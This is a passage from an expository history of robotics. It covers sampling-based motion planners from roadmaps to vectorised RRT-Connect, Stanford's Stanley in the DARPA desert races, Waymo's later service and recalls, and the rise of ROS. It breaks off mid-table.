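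Researchers in the 1980s looked for shortcuts. Lozano-Perez (1986), in *A Simple Motion Planning Algorithm for General Robot Manipulators*, approximated the forbidden regions with slices built from one-dimensional pieces. In Oussama Khatib's potential fields, the goal attracted the robot and obstacles repelled it. The robot moved like a ball rolling downhill, and it could get stuck before reaching the goal, as a ball can in a hollow. Karaman and Frazzoli (2011), in *Sampling-based Algorithms for Optimal Motion Planning*, write that practical uses of potential fields and of methods that divide space into cells were mostly limited to five dimensions or fewer.

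### Probabilistic roadmaps

Planning methods got past five dimensions by testing a sample of points in configuration space instead of computing the forbidden regions. To test a point, which represents one configuration of the arm, a program calculates where the arm's links would be in the room and checks whether they overlap anything. This is an ordinary three-dimensional calculation, and it takes little computing time however many joints the arm has.

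Around 1990, Jérôme Barraquand and Jean-Claude Latombe developed the Randomized Path Planner, which used potential fields but escaped from hollows in the field by moving at random for a while. It solved difficult problems for robots with 3 to 31 degrees of freedom, or independent ways of moving, and engineers used it to plan riveting on aircraft fuselages. It did badly when the only way out of a hollow was a narrow passage, because a random walk almost never finds one.

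Kavraki, Svestka and colleagues (1996), in *Probabilistic Roadmaps for Path Planning in High-Dimensional Configuration Spaces*, sampled the whole space and saved the results for reuse:

1. Choose a random position for every joint. Discard the configuration if the arm collides with something, and otherwise keep it as a node.
2. Take the nodes near the new one, closest first, and try to reach each by a simple path, usually a straight line in configuration space. Test the path for collisions at small intervals.
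3. If the path is clear, record a link. Skip any node that the network already connects to the new one.
4. After a set time, add extra nodes in regions that appear difficult, such as narrow gaps.
5. To plan a movement, link its start and goal to the network and search for a route between them, as a navigation app does with roads.

The program carries out the first four steps once for each workplace and repeats only the fifth for each new movement. This suits an arm that makes many different movements among obstacles that do not move.

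Kavraki and colleagues tested the method on a workstation of about 150 MIPS, using a simulated seven-joint arm that moved in a plane among obstacles with several narrow gates. They picked eight awkward configurations by hand and built 30 independent roadmaps for each of seven learning times, from 20 to 80 seconds. With a minute or more of learning, almost every attempt to connect these configurations to a roadmap succeeded, and planning a movement then usually took a fraction of a second. The Randomized Path Planner needed a few tens of minutes on average.

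Roadmaps were perhaps 20 to 30 times faster than the Randomized Path Planner, the best available alternative, a gain equal to between four and five doublings of hardware speed. On easier problems the older planner was as fast or faster. The gain over a grid of 100 steps per joint would be far larger, though nobody was planning with such a grid. One roadmap that took a minute to build required about 1.7 million collision checks, and the grid has 60 million times as many positions. Hardware would need about 26 doublings to make up that difference, or 52 years at one doubling every two years. The breakthrough therefore came in at least two steps, random walks and then roadmaps, and each solved some problems that earlier methods could not.

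Computers of the early 1980s could have run the roadmap method. At 1 MIPS, the minute of learning would have become two and a half hours, which is tolerable for a factory arm that will work in the same place for months. Faster hardware mattered more for testing such methods. The experiment's 210 roadmaps took about three hours of learning in total, and at 1 MIPS they would have taken 18 days.

The idea also did not depend on one person's luck. Teams at Stanford and Utrecht had developed similar planners separately before they wrote the 1996 paper together, and the paper mentions another group that reached a similar method independently. When several groups find an idea within a few years, circumstances have probably made it easier to find. Cheap workstations may have been one such circumstance, and the success of the random walks was probably another.

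### Rapidly-exploring random trees

A roadmap requires thousands of exact connections between pairs of configurations. That is easy for an arm, which can usually move straight from one configuration to the next, but hard for a car, which cannot slide sideways into a parking space. In 1998 Steven LaValle, then at Iowa State University, introduced a planner that needs no exact connections. LaValle, in *Rapidly-Exploring Random Trees*, describes how it grows a tree of reachable states:

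1. Start the tree with the robot's current state, which for a car includes its speed as well as its position.
2. Choose a random point anywhere in the space.
3. Find the state in the tree that lies nearest to that point.
4. From there, try the available controls, such as different steering angles, for a short time. Keep the one that ends closest to the random point without a collision.
5. Add the resulting state to the tree as a new branch, and repeat until a branch reaches the goal.

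The third step makes the tree grow towards unexplored space. Suppose the tree has reached only the first metre of a ten-metre corridor, with 11 states spaced ten centimetres apart. A random point in the corridor has about a 90% chance of being closest to the outermost state, so the tree usually grows outwards. If the program instead picked one of the 11 states at random, it would choose the outermost one only 9% of the time and would mostly revisit places it had already explored.

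LaValle applied rapidly-exploring random trees (RRTs) to problems with up to twelve dimensions, including a car that could only drive forward and turn left. In simple open spaces, the paths averaged 1.3 to 2 times the shortest possible length. A later version, RRT-Connect, grows one tree from the start and another from the goal and tries to join them, which is usually much faster.

### The guarantee the planners gave up

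Neither planner is complete. *A Random Sampling Scheme for Path Planning* proposed giving up some completeness for "a major gain in computing efficiency". The planners are still probabilistically complete, which means that if a path exists, the chance of missing it approaches zero as the number of samples grows. If no path exists, the planner keeps sampling until it runs out of time, so a failed search does not prove that the movement is impossible.

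A rough calculation shows how this guarantee works. Suppose a path passes through ten regions of configuration space, and the planner succeeds once it has at least one sample in every region. If each region fills 1% of the space, the chance that a given region is still empty after N samples is 0.99ᴺ, so the chance of failure is at most 10 × 0.99ᴺ. With 1,000 samples, this upper bound is about 0.04%. If each region fills only 0.01% of the space, reaching the same bound takes about 100,000 samples. *Analysis of Probabilistic Roadmaps for Path Planning* (Kavraki, Kolountzakis and Latombe, 1998) shows how the chance of failure depends on the path's length, its distance from obstacles and the number of nodes.

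The number of joints can still matter a great deal. With seven joints, a region that spans half of each joint's range fills 1/128 of the space of joint positions, but one that spans a tenth of each range fills only a ten-millionth. Sampling avoids mapping all the obstacles, but if every joint has to be within a narrow range at once, the number of samples needed still grows exponentially with the number of joints.

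Hsu, Latombe and Kurniawati, in *On the Probabilistic Foundations of Probabilistic Roadmap Planning*, therefore attribute the method's success to a property of the spaces that robots usually face, which they call visibility. In lecture slides, Hsu defines the visibility set of a configuration as everything that a straight, collision-free line can reach from it. If most configurations have large visibility sets, a few samples can cover nearly all the free space, and this does not depend directly on the number of joints. Narrow passages are the hard case because few straight lines get through them.

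This explains how sampling can work so well without contradicting Reif's proof. Reif could make his tunnels as difficult as he liked, while people usually build kitchens and factories with room to move. But no theorem guarantees that the next workplace will have that room.

The essential idea behind the random-sampling planners was to test individual configurations without building an explicit map of the obstacles. Randomness turned out to be less important than the planners' names suggest. Programmers can replace the random numbers with a fixed sequence that spreads points evenly through the space.

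### Paths that approach the optimum

For more than a decade, researchers had no general guarantee of path quality. Karaman and Frazzoli (2010), in *Incremental Sampling-based Algorithms for Optimal Motion Planning*, then proved that under mild assumptions, the best path in the basic random tree almost surely converges to a length greater than the shortest possible, however many samples are taken. The tree never revises its branches, so it keeps roundabout early routes.

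Karaman and Frazzoli's new planner, RRT*, revises the tree as it grows. When it adds a state, it checks whether nearby states can be reached by a better route through the new one, and reconnects them if so. It searches a smaller area for nearby states as the tree fills up. Karaman and Frazzoli derived the right rate of shrinkage from the mathematics of random geometric graphs, networks made by linking random points that lie close together. At that rate, the path approaches the best one with probability one, and the computing required stays within a constant factor of what the basic tree needs.

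The same mathematics also reduced the work of roadmap planning. A simplified roadmap planner already approached the best path, but its work grew as n², where n is the number of samples. The new version's work grows as n log n, according to the 2011 paper by Karaman and Frazzoli. For 10,000 samples, that is about 133,000 steps instead of 100 million, using base-2 logarithms and ignoring constant factors.

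This guarantee came from mathematics, since no amount of computing power would have given it to the basic random tree. The practical benefit was smaller than the theoretical one because engineers already used spare computing time to shorten a path after finding it. That often worked well enough, though it didn't guarantee the best path.

### The same planners on the same chips, 100 times faster

The next large gain came from AVX2, a set of vector instructions that can apply one operation to eight numbers at once. Ordinary Intel and AMD processors have widely included AVX2 since 2013, but motion planners made little use of it. Their searches proceed step by step, with many decisions along the way, and researchers generally believed that the basic operations were inherently serial, needed special hardware or had too much overhead to benefit from running in parallel.

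Thomason, Kingston and Kavraki (2023), in *Motions in Microseconds via Vectorized Sampling-Based Planning*, showed that this belief was wrong. They left the roadmap planner and RRT-Connect unchanged and rewrote the underlying operations. Their program checks several configurations at once, storing all the values for one joint side by side so that a single vector instruction can load them. A special compiler reads a standard description of the robot and generates code that computes its link positions without the usual branches. Spheres replace the detailed shapes of the links. The program first tests one large sphere around each link and tests smaller ones only if the large sphere touches something.

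Thomason and colleagues also changed how the program checks a movement for collisions, which takes up most of these planners' time. Suppose the program splits a movement into 64 positions, numbered 0 to 63, and an obstacle blocks positions 40 to 47. A program that checks the positions one by one from the start finds the collision on its 41st check. If it checks eight neighbouring positions at a time, it finds the collision in the sixth batch. Thomason and colleagues instead spread each batch along the whole movement. Their first batch contains positions 0, 8, 16, 24, 32, 40, 48 and 56, so it finds the collision immediately. If all eight are clear, the program shifts each by one position and checks again, covering the whole movement in eight batches.

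The rake combines a better order of checks with the chip's vector instructions. In this example, a program that checked one position at a time in the spread-out order would reach position 40 on its sixth check instead of its 41st. The vector instructions reduce those six checks to one. When the movement has no collision, the order makes no difference because the program must check all 64 positions, but the vector instructions still reduce 64 rounds to eight.

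Thomason and colleagues compared their program with two common setups that both use the same open-source planning library. MoveIt is the standard planner for the shared robot software ROS, and PyBullet is a simulator that researchers control from Python. All the programs used the same sequence of samples. The problems included reaching into shelves and boxes. The table gives median planning times for RRT-Connect in milliseconds.

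| Robot | Joints | PyBullet, desktop | MoveIt, desktop | Vectorised, desktop | Vectorised, small board |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Panda arm | 7 | 21.21 | 16.58 | 0.04 | 0.29 |
| Fetch | 8 | 461.48 | 243.80 | 1.12 | 5.76 |
| Baxter, two arms | 14 | 1,500.44 | 362.34 | 2.32 | 13.93 |

The median planning time for the seven-joint arm is 40 microseconds, or 25,000 plans per second on a single processor core. The paper's headline speedup of more than 500 times is relative to the PyBullet setup. Against MoveIt, the stronger comparison, Thomason and colleagues put the gain at 100 to 200 times across the three robots.

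### Hardware, algorithm or engineering

The small board in the table is a single-board computer that draws at most seven watts. Including it makes this one of the few cases where someone changed the program and the computer separately. The vectorised program runs five to seven times faster on the desktop than on the board. On the desktop, it plans more than 150 times faster than MoveIt for every robot in the table. Even on the board, it is 26 to 57 times faster than MoveIt on the desktop.

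But the desktop's vector instructions are hardware too, and the new program would be slower without them. Processing eight numbers at a time can make the program at most eight times faster. Dividing the 100- to 200-fold speedup by eight leaves a factor of 12 to 25, which must come from better ordering, simpler shapes and leaner code. This estimate is rough because the changes depend on one another. The spheres, for example, are useful partly because they are easy to check in batches.

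The case is a good example of a hardware overhang. Chipmakers had introduced the AVX2 instructions a decade earlier, and narrower versions had existed since 1999, but the standard planners gained little from them until somebody reorganised the code. Thomason and colleagues also tried AVX-512, a later instruction set that handles twice as many numbers at once, but their program ran more slowly than with AVX2.

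The result is better described as algorithmic progress than as a breakthrough, because the planners themselves were 23 and 27 years old and the new ideas were small and helped only in combination. This is closer to Hanson's picture of many small insights than to Yudkowsky's few deep ones. The result was also partly foreseeable. Anyone who read the chip's specification in 2013 could have seen that an eightfold gain might be possible, but few people looked for it while they believed that planning could not use it.

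How much faster planning helps a robot depends on the task. If an arm takes two seconds to carry out a reach, cutting the planning time from 17 milliseconds to 40 microseconds makes no noticeable difference. The speedup matters more on hard problems. For the Fetch robot, the slowest 5% of MoveIt's plans each took more than three seconds, while the slowest 5% of the vectorised program's plans each took more than 25 milliseconds. At the vectorised program's speed, a robot can make a new plan whenever something around it moves, and it can compare thousands of possible movements before deciding in which order to do several jobs. The planner still has to get the positions of obstacles from another system, such as a camera system, and it cannot correct them if they are wrong.

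### Graphics processors and learned planners

Other researchers have tried to speed up planning with more specialised hardware. Graphics processors (GPUs) carry out thousands of simple calculations in parallel. By 2023 one GPU planner, cuRobo, was improving many candidate movements at once, starting from the output of a partly parallel tree search. Another group had used a reprogrammable chip to check an entire roadmap for collisions at once. Thomason and colleagues say that the GPU methods perform well but need powerful processors, and that moving data to and from the GPU takes time. This delay can be tens of microseconds, about as long as their own program needs to produce a complete plan for the seven-joint arm. GPUs are therefore more useful when a robot needs many plans at once, or when a single problem is large enough to make the delay unimportant.

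Learning makes data another input to motion planning. A robot that works in one kitchen solves similar problems every day, and a planner that starts from nothing each time wastes that experience. Orthey and colleagues describe programs that store old paths and repair them for new problems, and neural networks that learn where to place samples. A learned sampler can put more points in the narrow gaps where uniform sampling is weakest, if the new workplace resembles the old ones. In Motion Policy Networks, a system from 2022, the neural network itself steers the arm after training on a dataset of finished motion plans. Such data is much easier to produce than human demonstrations, because a fast planner can generate it without anyone steering a robot.

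Textbooks still teach the older planners alongside learned methods. In *Principles of Robot Autonomy*, a Stanford course book dated October 2026, Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues give sampling-based planning its own part of the motion planning chapter, next to grids, exact geometric methods and potential fields. They also describe a shift towards trained policies that take over the planning step. They think combining the two approaches is often valuable, to a degree that depends on the robot's job.

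## The desert races of 2004 and 2005 and the driverless cars that followed

A motion planner needs the positions of obstacles. For a vehicle crossing a desert at speed, detecting obstacles is harder than steering around them, and two races in the Mojave Desert showed how quickly detection could improve. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, offered $1 million for the fastest driverless vehicle to complete a 142-mile course within ten hours. Thirteen vehicles came to the start in March 2004, and the best one covered 7.4 miles, about 5% of the course, according to DARPA's *Grand Challenge 2004 Final Report* (2004). In October 2005 DARPA repeated the race over 132 miles with a $2 million prize, and five of the 23 starters finished.

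The two races make a good natural experiment because the vehicles were not the obstacle. Thrun, Montemerlo and colleagues (2006) recall in *Stanley* that before each race, DARPA told the teams an ordinary four-wheel-drive pickup could physically drive the whole course. In the nineteen months between the races, the best distance rose almost 18-fold, while computers, at one doubling every two years, became only 1.7 times as fast.

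DARPA organised the first race partly because it was tired of waiting for faster hardware. Its 2004 report describes research vehicles that moved slowly because their methods needed so much computing. The researchers kept working on harder problems and assumed that Moore's law, the steady growth in the number of transistors on a chip, would speed the vehicles up later.

### The same teams, nineteen months apart

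Eleven teams started both races, and all eleven got farther the second time. The 2005 distances come from DARPA's report to Congress (2006). If a team entered two vehicles in one year, the table gives the better result.

| Team | Miles in 2004 | What went wrong in 2004 | Miles in 2005 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red Team (Carnegie Mellon) | 7.4 | Left the road on a mountain bend and caught on a bank | 132 |
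| SciAutonics | 6.7 | Stuck in an embankment | 16 |
| Team DAD | 6.0 | Stuck on a football-sized rock | 26 |
| Golem Group | 5.2 | Too little throttle for a steep hill | 22 |
| Caltech | 1.3 | Drove through a fence | 8 |
| TerraMax | 1.2 | Kept backing away from bushes | 132 |
| CIMAR | 0.45 | Tangled in wire | 14 |
| ENSCO | 0.2 | Flipped over on its first sharp turn | 81 |
| Virginia Tech | 0 | Brakes locked at the start | 44 |
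| Axion Racing | 0 | Circled the wrong way at the start | 66 |
| CajunBot | 0 | Brushed a wall at the start | 17 |

The distances exaggerate the improvement somewhat. The 2004 course reached mountain switchbacks within eight miles, while the 2005 course began on a dry lake bed and its worst stretch, Beer Bottle Pass, came at the end. The qualifying rounds show a smaller change. In 2004, 8 of 21 teams completed a 1.4-mile test course. In 2005, 23 of 43 completed a longer one at least once, although it included a tunnel that blocked satellite signals.

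### What Stanley carried

Stanford University had not entered the first race. Its vehicle, Stanley, won the second in 6 hours and 54 minutes with this equipment:

- a diesel Volkswagen Touareg, a production SUV, with electronic control of the steering, throttle, brakes and gears
- five laser range finders on the roof, tilted down at different angles and reaching about 25 metres
- a colour camera for the road farther ahead
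- two radars with a range of 200 metres, which the team decided not to use in the race
- a satellite positioning (GPS) receiver, a GPS compass and an inertial measurement unit, which senses acceleration and rotation
- six Pentium M computers in the boot, running Linux

Stanley's lasers were the German Sick scanners whose effect on indoor mapping Moravec had noted. At his price of about $5,000 each, the set cost around $25,000. Stanley was not short of computing power, since only three of its six computers ran the race software, while a fourth recorded data and two sat idle.

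Sebastian Thrun, who led the Stanford team, told the Sun Journal (2005) shortly after the race that his team had learned from watching others fail in 2004. Some rivals had spent time and money on custom vehicles and electronics, while Stanford used standard parts and treated the race as a software problem from the start.

Some of that software came from elsewhere. Stanley used Linux and a toolkit for passing messages between programs, developed at Carnegie Mellon, whose two vehicles were the favourites. The toolkit saved the team work, but it dated from 1998, so it cannot explain why the breakthrough came in 2005 and not 2004.

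### Estimating position from unreliable sensors

Stanley built its map of the ground from laser readings taken at successive moments, so it had to know exactly where it was and how it was tilted at each of them. No single sensor could supply that, because GPS drops out under bridges and inertial sensors drift. Bayesian filtering combines such sources by keeping a belief, meaning a probability for every possible state x of the vehicle, and updating it in two steps:

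1. Predict: bel⁻(xₜ) = ∫ p(xₜ | uₜ, xₜ₋₁) bel(xₜ₋₁) dxₜ₋₁
2. Correct: bel(xₜ) = η p(zₜ | xₜ) bel⁻(xₜ)

Here u is the vehicle's motion since the last update, z is the new sensor reading, and η is a constant that makes the probabilities add up to one. The first step spreads the belief out, because nobody knows exactly how far the vehicle moved. The second step narrows it again by giving more weight to the states in which the new reading would be likely.

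Suppose the prediction puts a car 100 metres down the road, with a typical error of 2 metres, and GPS puts it at 103 metres, with a typical error of 1 metre. If both errors follow bell curves, the rule weights each source by the inverse of its squared error. GPS therefore gets a weight of 4/(4 + 1), or 0.8. The new estimate is 102.4 metres, with a typical error of 0.9 metres, which is smaller than the error of either source alone.

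Handling only bell curves makes the calculation fast. This special case is the Kalman filter, which dates from 1960. Stanley used a 1997 variant, the unscented Kalman filter, which handles more complicated motion by tracking what happens to a few well-chosen sample states. The filter estimated 15 quantities 100 times a second, including the drift of the vehicle's inertial sensors. In one test on a paved road, Stanley drove 1.3 kilometres without GPS, and its position estimate was off by only 1.7 metres.

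### Telling rocks from a nodding car

Stanley's program divided the ground into a grid, as Moravec's had. It marked a cell as an obstacle if two laser points in it differed in height by more than 15 centimetres. But the lasers hit the ground up to 30 metres ahead, and at that distance an error of half a degree in the car's tilt moves a point up or down by about 26 centimetres. Whenever the car tilted on a bump, the program could mistake flat road for an obstacle. On a set of test data, it marked 12.6% of the drivable ground as obstacles, and such false obstacles could force Stanley off the road.

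Better instruments would have solved this, but Thrun and colleagues put their price at hundreds of thousands of dollars. They found a cheaper solution by plotting the false heights against the time between the two readings. Points from almost the same moment agreed well, and the errors grew with the delay. The new program therefore treated each height difference as uncertain, with a variance proportional to the time between the readings. It marked an obstacle only if

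p(|Zₖ − Zₘ| > δ) > α

where Zₖ and Zₘ are the two heights, δ is the height threshold and α is the required level of confidence. A step of 20 centimetres within a single scan is probably a rock. The same step between readings a second apart may only be the car nodding.

The test has several parameters that would have been hard to guess, so the program tuned them on data recorded while a person drove the car over clear ground only. It labelled the strip under the car as drivable and a strip on each side as obstacles. The side labels were often wrong, but nobody had to label the data by hand. The program then adjusted one parameter at a time, kept any change that improved its score on the recorded data, and tried smaller changes when nothing helped.

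On separate test data, false obstacles fell from 12.6% of the drivable area to 0.002%. The share of off-road ground marked as obstacles only fell from 22.6% to 22.0%, so the program had not just stopped detecting obstacles. The hardware did not change.

### A camera that learns from the lasers

The lasers detected obstacles reliably to about 22 metres, which was enough for 25 mph. From the 2004 course, the team estimated that Stanley would have to reach 35 mph to complete the challenge. A camera sees much farther, but dirt roads vary in colour, and the light and the dust on the lens keep changing. Stanley's program retrained itself as it drove:

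1. The lasers find a patch of drivable ground, usually 10 to 20 metres ahead.
2. The program works out where that patch appears in the camera image.
3. It groups the colours of the pixels inside the patch into a few clusters, each with an average and a spread.
4. It merges these clusters into its memory, adjusting similar old ones and replacing little-used ones when a new surface appears.
5. It marks other pixels as road if their colour is close to a remembered cluster and they connect to the patch.

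The camera system extended Stanley's view to about 70 metres and adapted from pavement to grass in less than a second. It had no influence on steering because colour is a poor guide to what is solid. If the camera system found no clear 40-metre corridor ahead, Stanley slowed to 25 mph and relied on the lasers.

The choice of learning algorithm seems to have mattered less than the idea of using one sensor's data to train the software that interprets another's. The team also tried a quite different algorithm, which did better on flat roads and worse on mountain roads. The team chose the colour-cluster method because it needed no examples of undrivable ground.

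Steering was simple by comparison. DARPA gave each team a file of 2,935 points marking the route, so Stanley only had to decide how far to shift sideways from it and how abruptly. It followed the chosen path by turning its front wheels parallel to the path and adding a correction of arctan(kx/u), where x is the distance from the path, u the speed and k a constant. With k = 1, a car half a metre off the path at 10 metres per second turns its wheels by an extra 2.9 degrees.

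### What desert testing contributed

The team discovered the false obstacles in the desert, where it had a complete vehicle running almost a year before the race. In the Sun Journal, Thrun describes learning from human driving as part of the debugging, during about 1,200 miles of off-road tests. Other fixes were more mundane. For example, the team left out the radar, which had worked well in trials, because a faulty device driver kept stalling the computer that read it.

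Thrun and colleagues tracked their progress by the average distance between catastrophic failures, in which a person had to take over. That distance rose from about 1 mile in December 2004 to 20 miles in July 2005. Stanley then drove its last 418 test miles before the qualifying round without a catastrophic failure.

The result looked sudden because the chance of finishing rises steeply as failures become rarer. If failures occur at random, on average once every d miles, the chance of driving 132 miles without one is e^(−132/d). That is about one in 700 at 20 miles between failures, and 73% at 418 miles. In July an observer would have bet heavily against Stanley, although it had already made most of the doublings in reliability it needed. The Sun Journal's columnist was so disappointed by the 2004 race that he skipped the second one.

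Stanley still had a serious bug on race day. Its laser data stalled 17 times, mostly between miles 22 and 35, which put phantom obstacles on the map. Four stalls caused large swerves, and in one of them Stanley drove onto a roadside bank, which happened to be drivable.

### Breakthrough or integration

The laser test was arguably an algorithmic breakthrough for Stanley. It did on cheap instruments what otherwise required very expensive ones, and nobody had planned it. But it was not essential for finishing the race. Carnegie Mellon's Red Team handled the same shaking by mounting its laser on a gimbal stabilised with gyroscopes. Its truck, Sandstorm, had gone 7.4 miles in 2004 and now finished in 7:04:50, eleven minutes behind Stanley, according to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *Five robots finish DARPA racecourse* (2005). Thrun and colleagues estimate that without the camera Stanley would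 still have finished, but in about 7 hours and 5 minutes, so the camera may have decided who won.

Most of the theory already existed. The method for fitting the colour clusters was in a 1973 textbook, Dean Pomerleau had trained a driving program on human examples by 1993, and the path planner resembled one from 1998. Even the newer variant of the Kalman filter was eight years old. The teams added modest ideas about where to apply these methods and did a great deal of work to make about thirty programs run together without crashing. DARPA concluded that all the 2005 vehicles were mechanically capable of finishing and that the contest was "in large measure a software race". It had also chosen the race format to reward integration of the whole system over research on single components.

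These were small insights in Hanson's sense, but they depended on an older and deeper one, that a robot should reason about how wrong its sensors might be. By 2004 there was a backlog of unused theory, and a deadline and a prize got people to use it. Applications rose from 106 for the first race to 195 for the second, and 160 of those 195 came from new teams. DARPA had bought more lottery tickets, in Moravec's terms, by spending about $10 million, including the prize, to attract more teams.

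### From the desert to city streets

Stanley could not drive in traffic, and its software could not distinguish tall grass from rocks. The organisers stopped a slower robot whenever a faster one needed to pass, so that nothing nearby moved. Limits calculated before the race set Stanley's speed for 68% of the course.

DARPA held a harder third race, the Urban Challenge, in 2007 (DARPA, 2014). Vehicles had to obey traffic rules on the streets of a closed air base, among other robots and cars with human drivers. Six of the driverless vehicles finished, with Carnegie Mellon first and Stanford second.

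Most of those six carried a type of sensor that had first appeared in the desert races. Team DAD's truck covered only 26 miles in 2005, but it had a rotating lidar, which used lasers and 64 sensors to measure distances in every direction. Velodyne, the company behind the team, began selling it for about $75,000. In early 2017 Waymo, Google's former driverless-car project, said it had cut the cost of such a sensor by about 90% by building its own. In late 2024 the Chinese maker Hesai announced a simpler lidar for ordinary cars at under $200.

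The steady view predicts this kind of price decline. It matters most for building a large fleet, since a laboratory with one prototype can afford a $75,000 sensor. Cheaper sensors also do not solve the problem of interpreting what they detect. A lidar measures the shape of a person at the kerb, but the car's software has to recognise that shape as a pedestrian and predict whether the person will step out. Neural networks became much better at recognising objects from about 2012, when deep learning arrived in computer vision, and developers of driverless cars adopted them.

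Driverless cars needed both better hardware and better algorithms. With today's sensors and processors, Stanley's software would detect obstacles from farther away and react faster, but it still wouldn't distinguish a cyclist from any other obstacle. Today's neural networks for driving would run far too slowly on Stanley's computers to steer a car.

Google started its project in 2009 under Thrun. In October 2020, fifteen years after Stanley's win, Waymo opened a service without human drivers to the general public in the suburbs of Phoenix. It gave 250,000 paid rides a week in April 2025 and 500,000 in March 2026, according to company statements collected by the forecasting firm FutureSearch (2026). In November 2026 Waymo still put the figure at over half a million, short of the million a week that its *Delivering more for our riders in a year of incredible growth* (2025) had projected for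 the end of 2026. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports a fleet of 4,488 vehicles, which works out at about 16 rides per vehicle per day. In California, the cars drive nearly half their miles without a passenger, according to *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026).

### Why the next step took fifteen years

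A public driverless service has to work almost every day, while a race car has to work for only one, and this alone accounts for much of the delay. Stanford stopped testing its car, Stanley, after 418 miles without a failure. Traffic in the United States kills roughly one person for every 80 million miles driven, which is about 190,000 times as far. Closing that gap in fifteen years would require the distance between failures to double 17 to 18 times, or about once every ten months. The comparison is rough, because most of Stanley's failures would not have killed anybody and city streets are much harder than desert tracks. Still, reliability can improve rapidly for a long time without a visible result.

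Proving that a car is safe enough also takes many miles. To be 95% confident that a fleet causes fewer than one death per 80 million miles, a company needs about 240 million miles without a death. Waymo's present fleet, which drives 6 million miles a week by FutureSearch's count, would need 40 weeks. A hundred cars would need 34 years at the same mileage per car. Serious injuries are more common than deaths, so a company can measure their rate sooner. Waymo's *Accelerating our global growth* (2026) reports 90% fewer serious-injury crashes than human drivers have, over 127 million driverless miles. The number of vehicles on the road, and therefore their price, directly affects how fast a company can learn how safe they are.

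The remaining difficulties are mostly rare situations. On November 11, 2026, California barred Waymo from its freeways after three of its taxis entered a closed construction zone and another tried to pass a police car that was slowing traffic. Waymo then stopped using freeways throughout the country. It had already paused freeway service in May because of construction zones, recalled 3,800 vehicles in June and resumed the service in July, according to Engadget's *Waymo is pausing all freeway rides* (2026). Federal investigators are also examining why its cars pass stopped school buses. The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* reports that most of those violations came after a software update meant to prevent them.

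The cars' crash rate per mile in the federal data is falling, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026). But the repeated recalls suggest that fixing one failure at a time, which took Stanley from 1 mile to 418 in under a year, works less well for situations that rarely repeat exactly. Billy Riggs, a professor at the University of San Francisco, says in WFTV's *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on US freeways* (2026) that an automated car can identify everything on the roadway and still often misunderstand the context. For example, lidar can detect a row of cones, but it can't measure how their meaning changes when a worker is waving traffic through them.

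## Shared robot software: ROS and its successors

Stanley's programs exchanged messages through a toolkit from Carnegie Mellon, but each major laboratory then had its own software for joining a robot's parts together. Gates wanted a common standard, and robotics had one within a few years. The field's later history is a good test of the claim that shared code drives progress.

### From Robotics Studio to ROS

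Microsoft released Robotics Studio in December 2006. Besides the simulator and sensor tools that Gates described, it included a drag-and-drop language for people who could not program (Microsoft, 2006). Two years later, Microsoft (2008) counted more than 250,000 downloads and over 60 companies using or supporting it, but it did not become the standard. Microsoft stopped charging for the full version in May 2010, released a fourth version in 2012 and later closed its robotics team during a round of layoffs, according to MSPoweruser's *Microsoft Kills The Microsoft Research Robotics Team*.

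In *Robots Are the Next Revolution, So Why Isn't Anyone Acting Like It?* (IEEE Spectrum, about 2011), the technology writer Paul Miller said the studio was good for simulating simple robots but "isn't moving anything forward". He credited Microsoft with a larger, mostly accidental contribution, the Kinect depth sensor. The company began selling Kinect for its Xbox game console in November 2010, and hobbyists soon turned it into a cheap 3D sensor for robots. An industry much larger than robotics had paid for its development, as with drone motors and car batteries.

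The standard came instead from Stanford University and Willow Garage, a private robotics company in California. Keenan Wyrobek and Eric Berger, two Stanford doctoral students, had asked many robotics researchers how they spent their time. Wyrobek recalls in *The Origin Story of ROS, the Linux of Robotics* that they spent 90% of it rewriting existing code and building a test robot, which left at most 10% for new work.

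If that was right, a ten-month project contained one month of new work. Software that eliminated the other nine months would let a team do ten such projects in the same time. If it eliminated only half of those nine months, each project would still take five and a half months, so the team would complete fewer than two in ten months.

The result was the Robot Operating System, or ROS, which Quigley, Gerkey and colleagues presented in their May 2009 paper, *ROS*. Version 1.0 followed in January 2010. Anyone can use and change it for free, and companies can sell products built on it without publishing their own code. Quigley and colleagues praised much about Microsoft's product but thought nothing could replace fully public source code, because roboticists often have to debug new hardware and several layers of software at once.

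### How ROS works

Despite its name, ROS is software that runs on top of an operating system, usually Linux. It connects the many separate programs, called nodes, that control a robot. Nodes communicate by sending messages, such as a camera image or a list of joint angles. A node publishes its messages to a named topic, and any node that needs them subscribes to that topic. A publishing node can be written without specifying which nodes will receive its messages.

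A short text file defines the format of each message. In one example from Quigley and colleagues, a three-line definition of a set of 3D points automatically expands into 137 lines of C++ or 96 lines of Python, so programs in different languages can exchange the same data. Common formats also let a team replace a part, such as a lidar, without changing the rest of the robot's software, as long as the new part's driver publishes the same type of message.

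Suppose a team has a new idea for choosing where a robot should grip a mug. A simplified version of its system has five nodes:

1. A camera driver publishes images.
2. A recognition program subscribes to the images, finds the mug and publishes its position.
3. The team's own program reads the position and publishes a grip.
4. A motion planner works out how the arm can reach that grip without hitting anything.
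5. An arm driver turns the planned movement into motor commands.

The team writes the third node and can take the others from existing packages. A package is a folder of reusable code with a file listing the other packages it needs. Quigley and colleagues estimated that a real grasping experiment requires perhaps a dozen supporting nodes. These can keep running while the team edits and restarts its own node. ROS can also record the camera's messages and replay them later, so the team can test two versions of its program on identical input.

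Very little of this was new computer science. The navigation programs came from Player and the vision programs from OpenCV, both older open-source projects. ROS made it much easier to combine them.

### Adoption and estimated savings

ROS users downloaded 3.2 million packages in July 2015, according to R&D World's *The Robotics Revolution is Open Source* (2016), and 984 million in all of 2025, according to Open Robotics' *2025 ROS Metrics Report*. The average month in 2025 had about 26 times as many downloads as July 2015, a doubling roughly every two years. Open Robotics, which maintains ROS, calls its figures ballpark estimates. The number of internet addresses downloading packages is a better guide to the number of users, because one installation can include dozens of packages. That number rose by 56% in a year, to 1.3 million in October 2025. Open Robotics also knew of 1,579 companies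 using ROS.

Several organisations have estimated how much work ROS saved them. Simbe's estimate comes from the R&D World article, and the others come from *Robot Operating System 2* (Macenski, Foote and colleagues, 2022).

| Organisation | Work | Estimated effect of ROS and its simulator |
|---|---|---|
| Simbe (shop-inventory robots) | Whole product | 18 months instead of 22 years |
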